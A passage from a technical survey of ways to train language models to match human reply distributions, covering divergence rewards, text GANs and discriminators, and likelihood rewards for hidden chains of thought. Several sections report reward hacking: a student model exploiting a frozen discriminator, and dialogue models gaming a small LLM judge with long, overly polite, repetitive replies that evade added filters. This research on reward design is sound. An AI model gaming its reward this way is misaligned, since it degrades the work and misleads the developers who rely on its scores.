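| Reverse KL | 0.050 | 1.4% | 0.142 | 18.8% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.072 | 0.6% | 0.202 | 11.3% |

The forward KL fitted the target best but produced more invalid answers than squared error or Jensen-Shannon. When the prompt didn't list the options, every reward gave a worse fit and more invalid answers. That case is closer to conversation, where nobody supplies a list of possible replies.

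The other experiments combined the distributional reward with a reward for correct answers. The categories were the five natural languages for mathematics and five programming languages for competition programming. The original model wrote almost everything in English or Python, so supervised fine-tuning was needed first to get the model to produce all five languages in each domain. Training then ran for 1,200 steps with 16 answers per prompt. The evaluation prompts didn't mention a language.

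All four rewards came close to the uniform target in mathematics, with a median misfit below 0.008. They differed more on the target that excluded two languages. In programming, this target excluded Python and C++, the model's strongest languages, and the median misfit was 0.006 with the reverse KL and 0.095 with squared error. The reverse KL fitted best in five of the six combinations of dataset and target, although the forward KL had fitted best when correctness played no role. The experiments don't explain this reversal. The weight given to correctness affected the fit about as much as the choice of divergence.

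Matching a target distribution reduced accuracy. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct, and its last column gives the range of medians across rewards and targets.

| Problems | Correctness reward only | With a target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7 | 80.2–84.0 |
| MATH | 46.7 | 38.1–45.4 |
| CodeContests | 37.9 | 31.7–35.2 |

Part of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because the targets make the model use languages in which it is weaker. Accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher than that of the fine-tuned starting model. Rewarding a model for both human-like behaviour and quality creates a similar conflict, because people write some replies that would get low quality scores.

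In some runs, the model also nearly stopped producing one of the target's categories, writing it less than 2 per cent of the time. If all 16 answers fall into the same category, their distributional rewards are equal, so those rewards do not help bring the missing category back.

### Small groups and rare answers

Estimating p from a small group also shifts the optimum. Each answer counts towards the frequency of its own category, which makes that category look more common than it is among the other answers. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that including the answer itself adds pressure to concentrate on fewer outcomes, so the paper compares the target with the frequency among the other answers only. Subtracting the group mean brings back some of this pressure, because that mean includes the answer's own reward.

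The table shows where training with the squared-error reward leads on average when people say "yeah" 70 per cent of the time and the program subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Answers per group | Own answer counted | Own answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 80% |
| 8 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| 16 | 72.9% | 71.4% |
| 64 | 70.6% | 70.3% |

Groups of four or eight, which are common when generation takes a lot of compute, would noticeably exaggerate the majority answer. Jelassi and colleagues correct for this with a baseline that accounts for how the rewards depend on one another.

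Arabi and colleagues also tested two simpler rewards. The first scored a group of answers on its overall fit. One score for the whole group makes every advantage zero under GRPO, so they split 256 answers into four subgroups with separate scores, but the typical error on the main training tasks ended where it had started. The second reward used only the sign of the difference between target and frequency. It worked about as well as the full reward for common outcomes but failed for rare ones. In a group of 64, an outcome with a target of 0.1 per cent keeps a positive reward until its probability reaches about 1.1 per cent. Rare human replies therefore need a reward that reflects the size of the mismatch.

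Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained with the full reward to sample from distributions described in the prompt. When the prompt specified a 0.5 per cent probability of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8 per cent before training and 4.1 per cent afterwards. Error was measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's proportions and the target's, minus the error a perfect sampler would get by chance. On types of distribution absent from training, this error fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Supervised training on the target probabilities reached 0.406, but reduced the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.4 to 48.2 per cent. Training with the reward left the MMLU score almost unchanged.

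A second set of experiments used survey prompts that gave the proportions in which people in a country had answered an opinion question and asked the model for one answer. Training on these prompts and on simulated draws of coloured balls removed 80 to 92 per cent of the error on new prompts of the same kinds. It also removed 61 to 72 per cent of the error on a task the model had not trained on, about the book preferences of demographic groups. When the model had to infer the proportions from details such as the country, the error still fell by 56 to 69 per cent. The score on MMLU fell by 2.1 points this time.

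These tasks have at most six possible answers, and their true proportions are known. Free-form replies can vary far more, and their true proportions are unknown. For these, Arabi and colleagues suggest using example replies as the target and grading similarity instead of requiring exact matches. The reward would then be much like the one Jelassi and colleagues tested on code and translations.

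## Discriminators as learned rewards

For free-form replies, nobody knows the human proportions that the divergence rewards require, but examples of human text are plentiful. A discriminator is a classifier that learns from such examples to tell human text from the model's text. Its output is the model's reward, so the model gets a higher reward for text classified as human. The discriminator then trains again on the model's new output, and the two keep training in turn.

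In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues paired a generator with a discriminator in the generative adversarial network (GAN), which first succeeded with images. An image generator can use the discriminator's gradient to adjust each pixel slightly. Tokens are discrete, so most GANs for text use REINFORCE instead.

### What an ideal discriminator computes

Let D(y) be the probability that the discriminator assigns to text y being human. With equal numbers of human and generated texts, training it maximises

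Σ P(y) · log D(y) + Σ p(y) · log(1 − D(y)),

where P is the human distribution and p is the model's. An ideal discriminator can choose D separately for each text. Setting the derivative for one text to zero gives P/D − p/(1 − D) = 0, and therefore

D(y) = P(y) / (P(y) + p(y)).

If people say "yeah" 70 per cent of the time and "yes" 30 per cent, while the model says them 90 and 10 per cent of the time, D is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.44, for "yeah" and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75, for "yes". The classifier learns these values from labelled examples, so nobody has to compute P. Because it also reads the prompt, one human reply per prompt can be enough if many prompts are similar.

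A developer can turn D into a reward in several ways. One is to use the log-odds of D. Since D/(1 − D) = P/p, the log-odds equal log P − log p, which is the reverse-KL reward. Another is to use −log(1 − D), which equals log M − log p + log 2, where M is the midpoint of P and p. This is twice the Jensen-Shannon reward plus a constant.

| Reward | "yeah" | "yes" | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
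| log(D/(1 − D)) | −0.25 | 1.10 | Reverse KL |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.58 | 1.39 | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| D/(1 − D) | 0.78 | 3.00 | Forward KL |
| D | 0.44 | 0.75 | KL(P‖M) |

The third reward gives the same average update as maximum likelihood, as de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) note in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*. In theory, all four rewards lead to the human distribution, but they can behave differently during training. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better reward formulas and reports that the one it found gives a more informative signal.

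These results hold only while the discriminator is kept up to date with the generator. If the developer froze the discriminator in the example, "yes" would keep the higher reward and the model would end up always saying "yes". With retraining, the two rewards converge as the model approaches 70 per cent "yeah", where D is 0.5 for both words.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the reward also depends on which generated texts the discriminator trains on. Suppose the model has reached the target of 70 per cent "yeah", but half of the generated texts in the discriminator's training data come from an earlier version that said "yeah" 90 per cent of the time. The generated texts are then 80 per cent "yeah" overall, so D is 0.47 for "yeah" and 0.60 for "yes", and training pushes the model's share of "yeah" below the target.

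### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for the behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a constant reward fits any behaviour at all. A common way to narrow the choice is to assume that people maximise the reward plus α times the entropy of their behaviour. Their texts then follow a distribution proportional to exp(R/α), so the reward must be

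R(y) = α · log P(y) + a constant.

Training a model on this reward with the same entropy term gives each text a total reward of α · (log P(y) − log p(y)), apart from the constant, which is α times the log-odds of the ideal discriminator. The log P(y) term describes people and stays fixed, while the log p(y) term changes with the model. Without the log p(y) term, training would again lead to the single most likely text.

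Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016 for control tasks, gets its reward from a discriminator. In the version described in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026), the discriminator classifies each state-action pair (for text, a prefix and its next token) as the expert's or the learner's.

### One training cycle in SeqGAN

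SeqGAN, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses D itself as the reward. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the generator on human texts by maximum likelihood.
2. Sample texts from the generator and train the discriminator to separate them from the human ones.
3. Let the generator write a text. Weight each token by the average D of several sampled completions, and update the generator by REINFORCE.
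4. After one or more such updates, sample as many new texts as there are human ones and retrain the discriminator on both sets.
5. Return to step 3.

In their first test, Yu and colleagues used a recurrent network with random parameters, the "oracle", in place of human writers so that they could compute the exact probability of any text. They trained the generators on 10,000 sequences from the oracle, each 20 tokens long. The generators' sequences had an average surprisal under the oracle of 9.04 after maximum likelihood training, 8.95 after REINFORCE with a BLEU reward and 8.74 with SeqGAN.

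"SeqGAN: Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets with Policy Gradient" also reports a test of generators trained on 16,394 Chinese quatrains. Seventy experts judged whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems. On average, they attributed 60 per cent of the real poems to people, 54 per cent of SeqGAN's and 42 per cent of the maximum-likelihood model's. With only 20 poems from each source, it is uncertain how close SeqGAN's poems came to the real ones.

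The balance between steps 3 and 4 strongly affected training. With many generator updates per discriminator update, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its rewards became misleading. Training was stable when the discriminator trained on several fresh sets of generated texts after every round of generator updates.

### Adversarial training for conversation

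*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to replies in film dialogue. The discriminator takes the previous two utterances and the reply as input, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the reply being human. To give each token its own reward, the paper tested both sampled completions and a discriminator also trained on unfinished replies. Sampled completions worked better but took much longer.

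Human judges compared the adversarial model with a likelihood-trained model that reranks its candidate replies. For single replies, they preferred the adversarial model in 62 per cent of cases and the other model in 18 per cent. For three-turn conversations, the figures were 72 and 10 per cent. The hand-written dialogue reward from 2016 had improved whole conversations by a similar margin but made little difference to single replies.

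The evidence that the replies were more human-like is weaker. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier and measured how often it misclassified a model's replies as human, where 50 per cent would mean it did no better than chance. The rate was 9.8 per cent for the best adversarial model, 4.9 per cent for the likelihood model with greedy decoding, and 37.2 per cent for the likelihood model with sampling.

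Li and colleagues discount the last figure because sampled replies were often incoherent or irrelevant. A classifier could tell these from randomly chosen human replies only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the adversarial model's replies. The main classifier was also unreliable, as its error rate was off by 19 percentage points on average across four tests with known answers.

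The training data did not represent how people talk, because Li and colleagues removed human replies below a minimum length and reduced the influence of generic ones. Both steps may improve conversation, but they also teach the model to say "no" or "I don't know" less often than people do.

The method brought no clear gain in preliminary experiments on translation. Li and colleagues suspect that it helps most where many different outputs are acceptable.

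### How adversarial training fails

If the discriminator separates human from generated text almost perfectly, using its output D as the reward gives all generated texts nearly the same reward. Suppose D is 0.001 for one generated text and 0.002 for another. The difference of 0.001 hardly changes the generator. The log-odds differ by about 0.69, so they still provide a signal, but the ranking may be mostly noise. GRPO would also magnify the difference in D, along with any noise in it.

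Li and colleagues found that the generator's perplexity rose sharply after a few hours of purely adversarial training, even though it had started from a trained model. Low rewards on every sample indicate that the generator's texts are bad but give no example of a good one. To remedy this, they alternated adversarial updates with maximum-likelihood updates on the real replies.

A second failure is mode collapse. Between discriminator updates, D is a fixed score, so the generator can increase its reward by concentrating on the texts that score highest. Retraining D lowers the score of overused texts, but the generator may then move to another narrow set. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) observed a sharp drop in entropy as soon as adversarial training began. Most of the official implementations of published methods that they tried were prone to extreme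 mode collapse.

Adversarial training also depended heavily on the warm start. Caccia and colleagues built their own version of SeqGAN with improvements from later papers and searched 300 combinations of settings. The best versions had the smallest learning rate and a lot of likelihood training beforehand, so adversarial training had changed them least.

### Quality against diversity

Most early papers on text GANs measured only the quality of single texts. Lowering the temperature of an ordinary model raises quality but reduces diversity, so a GAN could appear better just by producing less diverse text. Caccia and colleagues separated the two effects by sampling from each model at a range of temperatures and comparing the resulting curves of quality against diversity. Their likelihood-trained model used the same code as their GAN but had a sixth as many trials to find good settings.

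An inverse-reinforcement-learning method from 2018 reached a surprisal of 6.91 on the oracle task from SeqGAN, the best (lowest) of four published adversarial results. The likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, but 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001. At the lowest temperature it repeated the same sequence, so the measure on which SeqGAN had won does not reflect variety at all.

The table shows results for news sentences. BLEU-5 counts sequences of up to five words shared with real news. Self-BLEU-5 counts those shared with the model's other sentences, so a lower value means more variety.

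| Source of sentences | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN, a later variant | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood-trained model beat LeakGAN on both measures at once. SeqGAN's sentences were more varied at the settings shown but much lower in quality. Over the whole range of temperatures, maximum likelihood gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than every GAN trained by reinforcement learning. For human-like text, though, the goal is to match the scores of real news, not to get the highest BLEU.

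BLEU-5 is a crude measure of quality. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that a simple model using only a few preceding words scored almost as well as real news, although its sentences were very poor. Caccia and colleagues reached the same conclusion with two other measures. One scores generated sentences with a language model trained on real text, and the other scores real text with a language model trained on generated sentences. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues caution that such measures may favour likelihood-trained models, because the scoring models are trained in the same way.

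### Training without a warm start

de Masson d'Autume and colleagues replied with ScratchGAN, which trains a text generator without any maximum likelihood. Its discriminator is a recurrent network that scores the text after every token, so the generator gets useful feedback even while its full sentences are easy to recognise as fake. Each token earns 2D − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, plus discounted rewards for later tokens. On news, the best discount factor was 0.23, so a reward two tokens later counted for only about 5 per cent. The generator therefore learned mainly to choose plausible next words.

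Batches of 512 or 768 sentences reduced the gradient noise and brought the largest improvement. Regularisation, which kept the discriminator from memorising the training texts, also helped considerably. None of 50 training runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed. The best versions used word representations from an earlier model, so their generators started with some information about language.

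ScratchGAN did slightly better than maximum likelihood on the Fréchet embedding distance, which compares the average and spread of sentence representations in real and generated text. On news, its distance was 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a similar earlier GAN without a warm start. But its perplexity on real news was 154, compared with 42 for the likelihood-trained model, so it assigned about 3.7 times less probability on average to the words people wrote. Maximum likelihood has an advantage here because it optimises perplexity directly, but a gap this large means that ScratchGAN often gives too little probability to what people write.

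A generator trained on a discriminator's reward learns only the characteristics of human text that the discriminator detects. In early experiments, the generator rarely produced short or long sentences, although a recurrent discriminator should have been able to detect this. Adding each word's position to the discriminator's input mostly corrected the problem.

### Sampling at low temperature

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, traced part of the problem to the discriminator's training texts. They trained discriminators on summaries from a likelihood-trained model. One trained on samples at temperature 1 gave similar samples an average probability of 0.23 of being human. It gave greedy summaries 0.76, almost the same as the 0.79 it gave human ones, so it was least reliable on the kind of text the model produces in actual use.

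ColdGANs samples at a low temperature, such as 0.2, and trains both the generator and the discriminator on these samples. Importance ratios correct the generator's update for the changed sampling. The reward is 1 if the discriminator classifies a text as human and 0 otherwise. To keep the two networks from cycling, one per cent of the discriminator's training examples come from recent versions of the generator. Removing these examples changed the results little.

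The table gives results for a 60-million-parameter model that writes questions about a passage or summarises news articles.

| Training | Questions (BLEU-4) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| Adversarial, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| Adversarial, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 40.74 |

Ordinary sampling made the model worse, as in earlier work, and cold sampling made it slightly better. With a 400-million-parameter model, the best version raised BLEU-4 by 0.37 points and ROUGE-L by 0.22. On news sentences generated without a prompt, ColdGANs beat maximum likelihood over the whole curve of BLEU against self-BLEU, which Scialom and colleagues believe no text GAN had done before.

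Better scores did not always mean more human-like text. Three English speakers rated the questions for fluency from 1 to 5. Human questions averaged 3.66, those from the larger likelihood-trained model 3.80 and those from ColdGANs 4.36. Scialom and colleagues suggest that people write more informally and make more grammatical mistakes. If so, ColdGANs moved away from human writing on this measure, and an ideal discriminator would have penalised that.

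Cold sampling also changes the target. An ideal discriminator that sees only cold samples gives every sample the same reward when those samples match people. If people say "yeah" 70 per cent of the time and the temperature is 0.5, the model's own probability of "yeah" at that point is about 60 per cent. The model would match people only when sampled at the temperature used in training.

### The return with large models

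Adversarial rewards returned in 2025 as a way to train a student model to imitate a teacher model when the teacher's texts are available but its probabilities are not. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) presents one such method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an output layer that produces a single score. It trains as a preference model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from the teacher and one from the student, with the teacher's reply always labelled as preferred.

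If one of two replies, y and y′, comes from the teacher and the other from the student, the probability that y is the teacher's depends only on the difference between their values of log(P/p), where P is now the teacher's distribution and p is the student's. The ideal score is therefore log P − log p, plus a constant for each prompt. Ordinary on-policy distillation computes this reward from the teacher's probabilities, while GAD approximates it from texts alone.

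The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students had 3 to 14 billion parameters. The student and the discriminator trained on the teacher's replies for one epoch, then went through two epochs of adversarial training with GRPO. The table gives GPT-4o's average ratings of replies to 500 held-out prompts, on which the teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on teacher's replies | GAD |
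|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Human raters also preferred GAD. In almost all comparisons, they chose it in over half of cases and the alternative in under 30 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter student's score fell to 49.7 without the generator's warm start and to 49.0 without the discriminator's, slightly below plain fine-tuning.

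Ye and colleagues also tried training the discriminator first and then freezing it. The student started to exploit the frozen discriminator after about 300 steps and wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept retraining the discriminator, they saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

Other recent methods combine a discriminator with a check for correct answers. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewards a model for verified answers and for resembling human demonstrations, because a correctness check leaves much of a text's quality unconstrained. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes two methods from 2025. AIRL-S trains a step-level reward model adversarially on correct solutions and adds a reward for the right answer. RARO, by contrast, needs only demonstrations and trains a single model as both generator and discriminator.

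GAD beat fine-tuning with every student tested, so the old conclusion against adversarial training no longer holds for the quality of single texts, though it has not been overturned for matching a distribution. Ye and colleagues selected each model by its GPT-4o rating and an acceptable reply length, and their main comparisons did not measure variety. In a small simulation where the student could not represent the whole teacher distribution, GAD concentrated on part of it while fine-tuning spread over all of it, as expected from the reverse and forward KL respectively. ColdGANs beat maximum likelihood on variety and quality together, but only on BLEU-based measures. A fair test for large models would repeat the temperature comparison with real people's replies as the target.

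## The likelihood of the real human reply as a reward

A discriminator has to learn what distinguishes human text before it can reward anything. A dataset of conversations allows a more direct reward, which is the probability the model gives to the reply the person wrote (the reference reply). If the model replies straight away, maximising the logarithm of this probability is supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't need REINFORCE because it involves no sampling.

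REINFORCE is necessary if the model first writes a chain of thought (reasoning that the other person never sees). No dataset records what people thought before they replied, so the model has to generate the thoughts by sampling tokens, and gradients can't pass through that sampling.

### Training a hidden thought

Let x be the conversation so far, z the thought and y* the real human reply. For each conversation, the program samples several thoughts and appends the real reply to each one. It then runs the model over each result, without generating a new reply, to compute the thought's reward, log p(y* | x, z), which is the log-probability of the real reply given the conversation and that thought.

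The objective for one conversation is the average reward over thoughts:

L = Σ p(z | x) · log p(y* | x, z).

Both factors depend on the model's parameters, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇L = Σ ∇p(z | x) · log p(y* | x, z) + Σ p(z | x) · ∇log p(y* | x, z).

Replacing ∇p(z | x) with p(z | x) · ∇log p(z | x), as in the derivation of REINFORCE, turns both sums into averages over sampled thoughts. With a baseline b, the estimate from one thought is

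(log p(y* | x, z) − b) · ∇log p(z | x) + ∇log p(y* | x, z).

The part with the baseline is REINFORCE applied to the thought. The rest is the supervised fine-tuning gradient for the real reply, with the thought as extra context.

Suppose the manager asks Dana to cover Saturday and Dana answers, "Sorry, can't." Half of the model's thoughts mention her son's football, and the reply has a probability of 0.2 after them. The other half mention that most of the staff agree, and the reply has a probability of 0.02 after those. With one thought of each kind and a leave-one-out baseline, the football thought has an advantage of ln(0.2/0.02), or about 2.3, and the other has an advantage of about −2.3. Training therefore makes the football thought more likely, although nobody labelled it as good.

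### A lower bound on the likelihood

The model's overall probability of giving the reply is the average of p(y* | x, z) over thoughts. Ideally, a developer would maximise the logarithm of this average, which is the log-likelihood, but L is the average of the logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, L is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. In the example, L is −2.76 and the log-likelihood is ln 0.11, or −2.21.

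*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the gap as the KL divergence between the model's distribution of thoughts and its distribution of thoughts given the real reply. In the example, those distributions are 50/50 and 91/9, and the divergence is 0.55, which equals the gap. The paper's method, JEPO, narrows the gap by averaging the reply's probability over n thoughts before taking the logarithm. With two thoughts, the bound in the example rises to −2.48, which halves the gap.

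With fixed scores, the expected reward is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring reply. Likelihood avoids this problem because the average log-probability of people's replies is highest when the model gives each reply as often as people do, as in the example of the staff's answers about Saturday. The scored replies come from people, and their scores change as the model's probabilities change.

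The lower bound has the same optimum, but it penalises thoughts that commit to one answer when real answers vary. Suppose 60 per cent of the staff agree to work on Saturday. A model could generate a thought that the employee will agree in 60 per cent of samples and a thought that the employee will refuse in the other 40 per cent, then give the matching reply with probability 0.99. Its replies would have almost the right proportions, with a true log-likelihood of −0.67, but L would be only −2.2. If every thought instead left the probabilities of the two replies at 60/40, both measures would be −0.67. Training on the bound therefore favours thoughts that bring up relevant facts over thoughts that pick an answer at random.

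### Probability without the logarithm

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which uses the plain probability p(y* | x, z) as the reward. This is the chance that an answer sampled after the thought would match the reference exactly, so the expected reward is the same as with a program that checks for an exact match. The estimate is less noisy because VeriFree doesn't sample the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2 per cent after this training and 65.9 per cent after training with another model as the checker.

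Under this reward, the supervised part of the gradient is also multiplied by p(y* | x, z), so the model learns little from the answer when the thought was bad. Zhou and colleagues consider this an advantage. If a thought ends with 7 apples and the right answer is 6, the logarithmic version still trains the model to write "6" after it, which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning.

The plain probability of the real reply is a seriously flawed reward for human-like text, because its average over people's replies is highest when the model always gives the most common one. The model also learns almost nothing from a real reply that was improbable after every thought, and these rare replies are the most important ones for it to learn.

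*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average probability of an answer's tokens as the reward, instead of the probability of the whole answer. In the paper's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. A different choice of synonym might raise the first to 0.05, which would multiply the product by five but raise the average only from 0.537 to 0.55. Accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science questions, was 55.4 per cent with the average and 33.5 per cent with a reward based on the likelihood of the whole answer. The average suits questions with a known answer, but for a one-token reply it equals that token's probability, so it too favours giving the most common reply every time.

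RLPR also subtracts the score that the answer gets without any thought, and sets negative results to zero. Within a group, only the cut-off at zero can matter, because the group baseline removes any constant such as the subtracted score. The cut-off gives the same reward to every thought that lowers the answer's score. Without this step, accuracy on TheoremQA fell by 2.7 points.

### Likelihood against a judge in everyday dialogue

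In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared the likelihood reward with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score texts. They used DailyDialog, a collection of conversations written to resemble everyday talk. They split its 11,118 training dialogues at every turn to get 76,052 examples of a conversation and the reply that followed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward, with and without thinking. Likelihood without thinking is supervised fine-tuning, and the other three conditions used GRPO with 16 samples per conversation.

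The judge was another copy of the same 3-billion-parameter model. It compared the generated reply with the real one and awarded up to one point each for similar meaning and for including all the information.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the trained models by measuring the average log-probability of real replies held out from training. Two annotators also compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply in each pair. A win rate of 50 per cent means the annotators had no overall preference.

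| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Likelihood, no thinking (supervised fine-tuning) | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with thinking | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge, no thinking | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with thinking | −10.2 | 0% |

The log-probabilities are presumably averages per token, since −1.24 would be implausibly high for a whole reply. If so, the model trained with thinking gave each token of the real reply, on average, about 1.6 times the probability that the fine-tuned model did.

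The models trained with the judge showed clear reward hacking. Their scores from the judge kept rising, to about 1.4 out of 2 without thinking and 1.8 with it, while their replies became long, overly polite and full of needless reassurance. Some replies repeated recent turns word for word or offered several alternatives in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues added filters and a reward for length, but the model learned other ways to raise its score. Thinking made the hacking worse, although it had helped with the likelihood reward.

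The failure is limited evidence because the judge was so small. Gandhi and colleagues chose it because its scores correlated with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, whose scores had correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on 50 examples. The tricks that fooled the small judge worked less well on Claude, which was too expensive to use in training. The judge's instructions also matter, because a reply can score points for completeness by covering everything the real one might contain. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) instead asks its judge which of two replies the real person wrote.

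The advantage of likelihood over this judge is too large to be due to chance, but that of thinking over plain fine-tuning is much less certain. The two win rates differ by 2.5 points, or five of 200 judgments, and each has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Gandhi and colleagues also give examples in which thinking seems to help. In one dialogue with a sick child, the model trained with thinking has the mother offer to call the doctor and stay at home, while the fine-tuned model has her suggest that the child go to the doctor. These examples are suggestive, but it would be easy to find a few like them among thousands of replies.

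The difference in log-probability is large, but the two training runs also differed in other ways. For instance, supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high. A broader comparison of likelihood rewards found that thinking gave no such benefit on long answers.

### Short and long answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared these rewards on four datasets, using two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen. Two of the datasets have short mathematical answers that a program can check. The other two, NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) and Alpaca (general instructions with written responses), have long answers.

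The table shows results for the Qwen model on the MATH competition problems, averaged over two runs. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer, so lower is better.

| Reward | Correct, greedy decoding | Correct, sampled at temperature 1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 |
| Exact match | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Average token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
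| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| Average token log-probability | 56.1% | 42.5% | 1.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no thinking | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

With greedy decoding, models trained with the different rewards perform about equally well. With sampling, the model trained with the log-probability reward loses more than 12 points, because this reward trains it to keep some probability on every plausible answer. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to a log-probability reward but only 0.0099 to a probability reward. A student who wants the right answer would prefer the exact-match model, but spreading the probability is desirable for simulating people, because they give different answers.

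The log-probability reward with thinking gave a lower perplexity than supervised fine-tuning without thinking, and three times as many correct answers. Thinking helps here because a competition problem takes several steps to solve, and the short answer leaves no room to work them out.

The results on long answers were quite different. The table again shows results for the Qwen model. Thought length is in tokens and includes a few formatting tokens, which is why the length for supervised fine-tuning is 5.

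| Reward | Perplexity, proofs | Thought length | Perplexity, Alpaca | Thought length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.27 | 225.6 | 4.04 | 83.7 |
| Probability | 3.27 | 225.2 | 3.66 | 16.6 |
| Average token probability | 2.78 | 10.0 | 2.46 | 15.2 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5.3 | 2.44 | 16.7 |
| JEPO | 2.78 | 14.1 | 2.45 | 16.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.77 | 5.0 | 2.44 | 5.0 |

The model learned nothing about proofs when the reward was the plain probability, because the probability of any exact long text is close to zero. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A much better thought that raises each token's probability to 0.55 makes the text almost 14,000 times as likely, but increases the reward by only about 10⁻²⁶. The log-probability increases by 9.5, which is a strong signal.

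The log-probability reward did work, but only as well as supervised fine-tuning, because the model had almost stopped thinking.

### Why the thoughts shrink

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found one reason why thoughts became shorter during training. They sampled 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 problems from the starting models. For the same problem, longer thoughts tended to go with a lower log-probability of the reference answer. A group baseline compares thoughts on the same problem, so REINFORCE favoured the shorter ones from the start. On MATH, the thoughts became longer again once the model had learned to use them, but on tasks with long answers they stayed short.

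Forcing the model to keep thinking didn't help. A KL penalty or a penalty for short thoughts kept the thoughts from shrinking but lowered the probability of the real answers. In another experiment, Kwiatkowski and colleagues first fine-tuned the Llama model to write the reference proofs after its own thoughts, so that it was trained on contexts that included them. The thoughts then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the final perplexity was still no better than with supervised fine-tuning.

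They suggest two possible reasons. The benefit may take longer to appear than the initial harm, because it is hard to assign credit to the useful tokens in a long thought. Alternatively, a long answer may give the model enough room to reason internally as it writes, which would make a separate thought redundant.

Tang and colleagues' results partly support the view that training needs more time. Models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with JEPO eventually assigned more probability to unseen proofs than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, that training lasted about ten times as long as their own. Much of the improvement still depended on the supervised part of the gradient. When Tang and colleagues removed it, the 70-billion-parameter model learned more slowly and plateaued at a worse level.

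Most replies in everyday conversation are closer in length to a mathematical answer than to a proof, but they seldom need several steps of calculation. Thinking may help mainly when the model has to connect facts to predict the reply, such as Dana's refusals and her son's football. When thinking doesn't help, supervised fine-tuning gives the same result with far less computation.

### One reply, its length and its wording

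Each conversation usually has only one reference reply, although the person could have said many other things. This makes the reward noisy, but not biased towards one kind of reply. If Dana refuses, a thought that gave refusal a probability of 0.9 gets a higher reward than one that gave it 0.4. But if 60 per cent of people in her position agree, the first thought's reward averages −1.42 over many such cases and the second's averages −0.67. The model needs enough similar conversations for this averaging to work. With few conversations and many passes over them, it can memorise the replies.

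In question answering, a single reference creates a different problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, notes that probability rewards give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct this by training on several equivalent versions of each mathematical answer, but accuracy improved only slightly.

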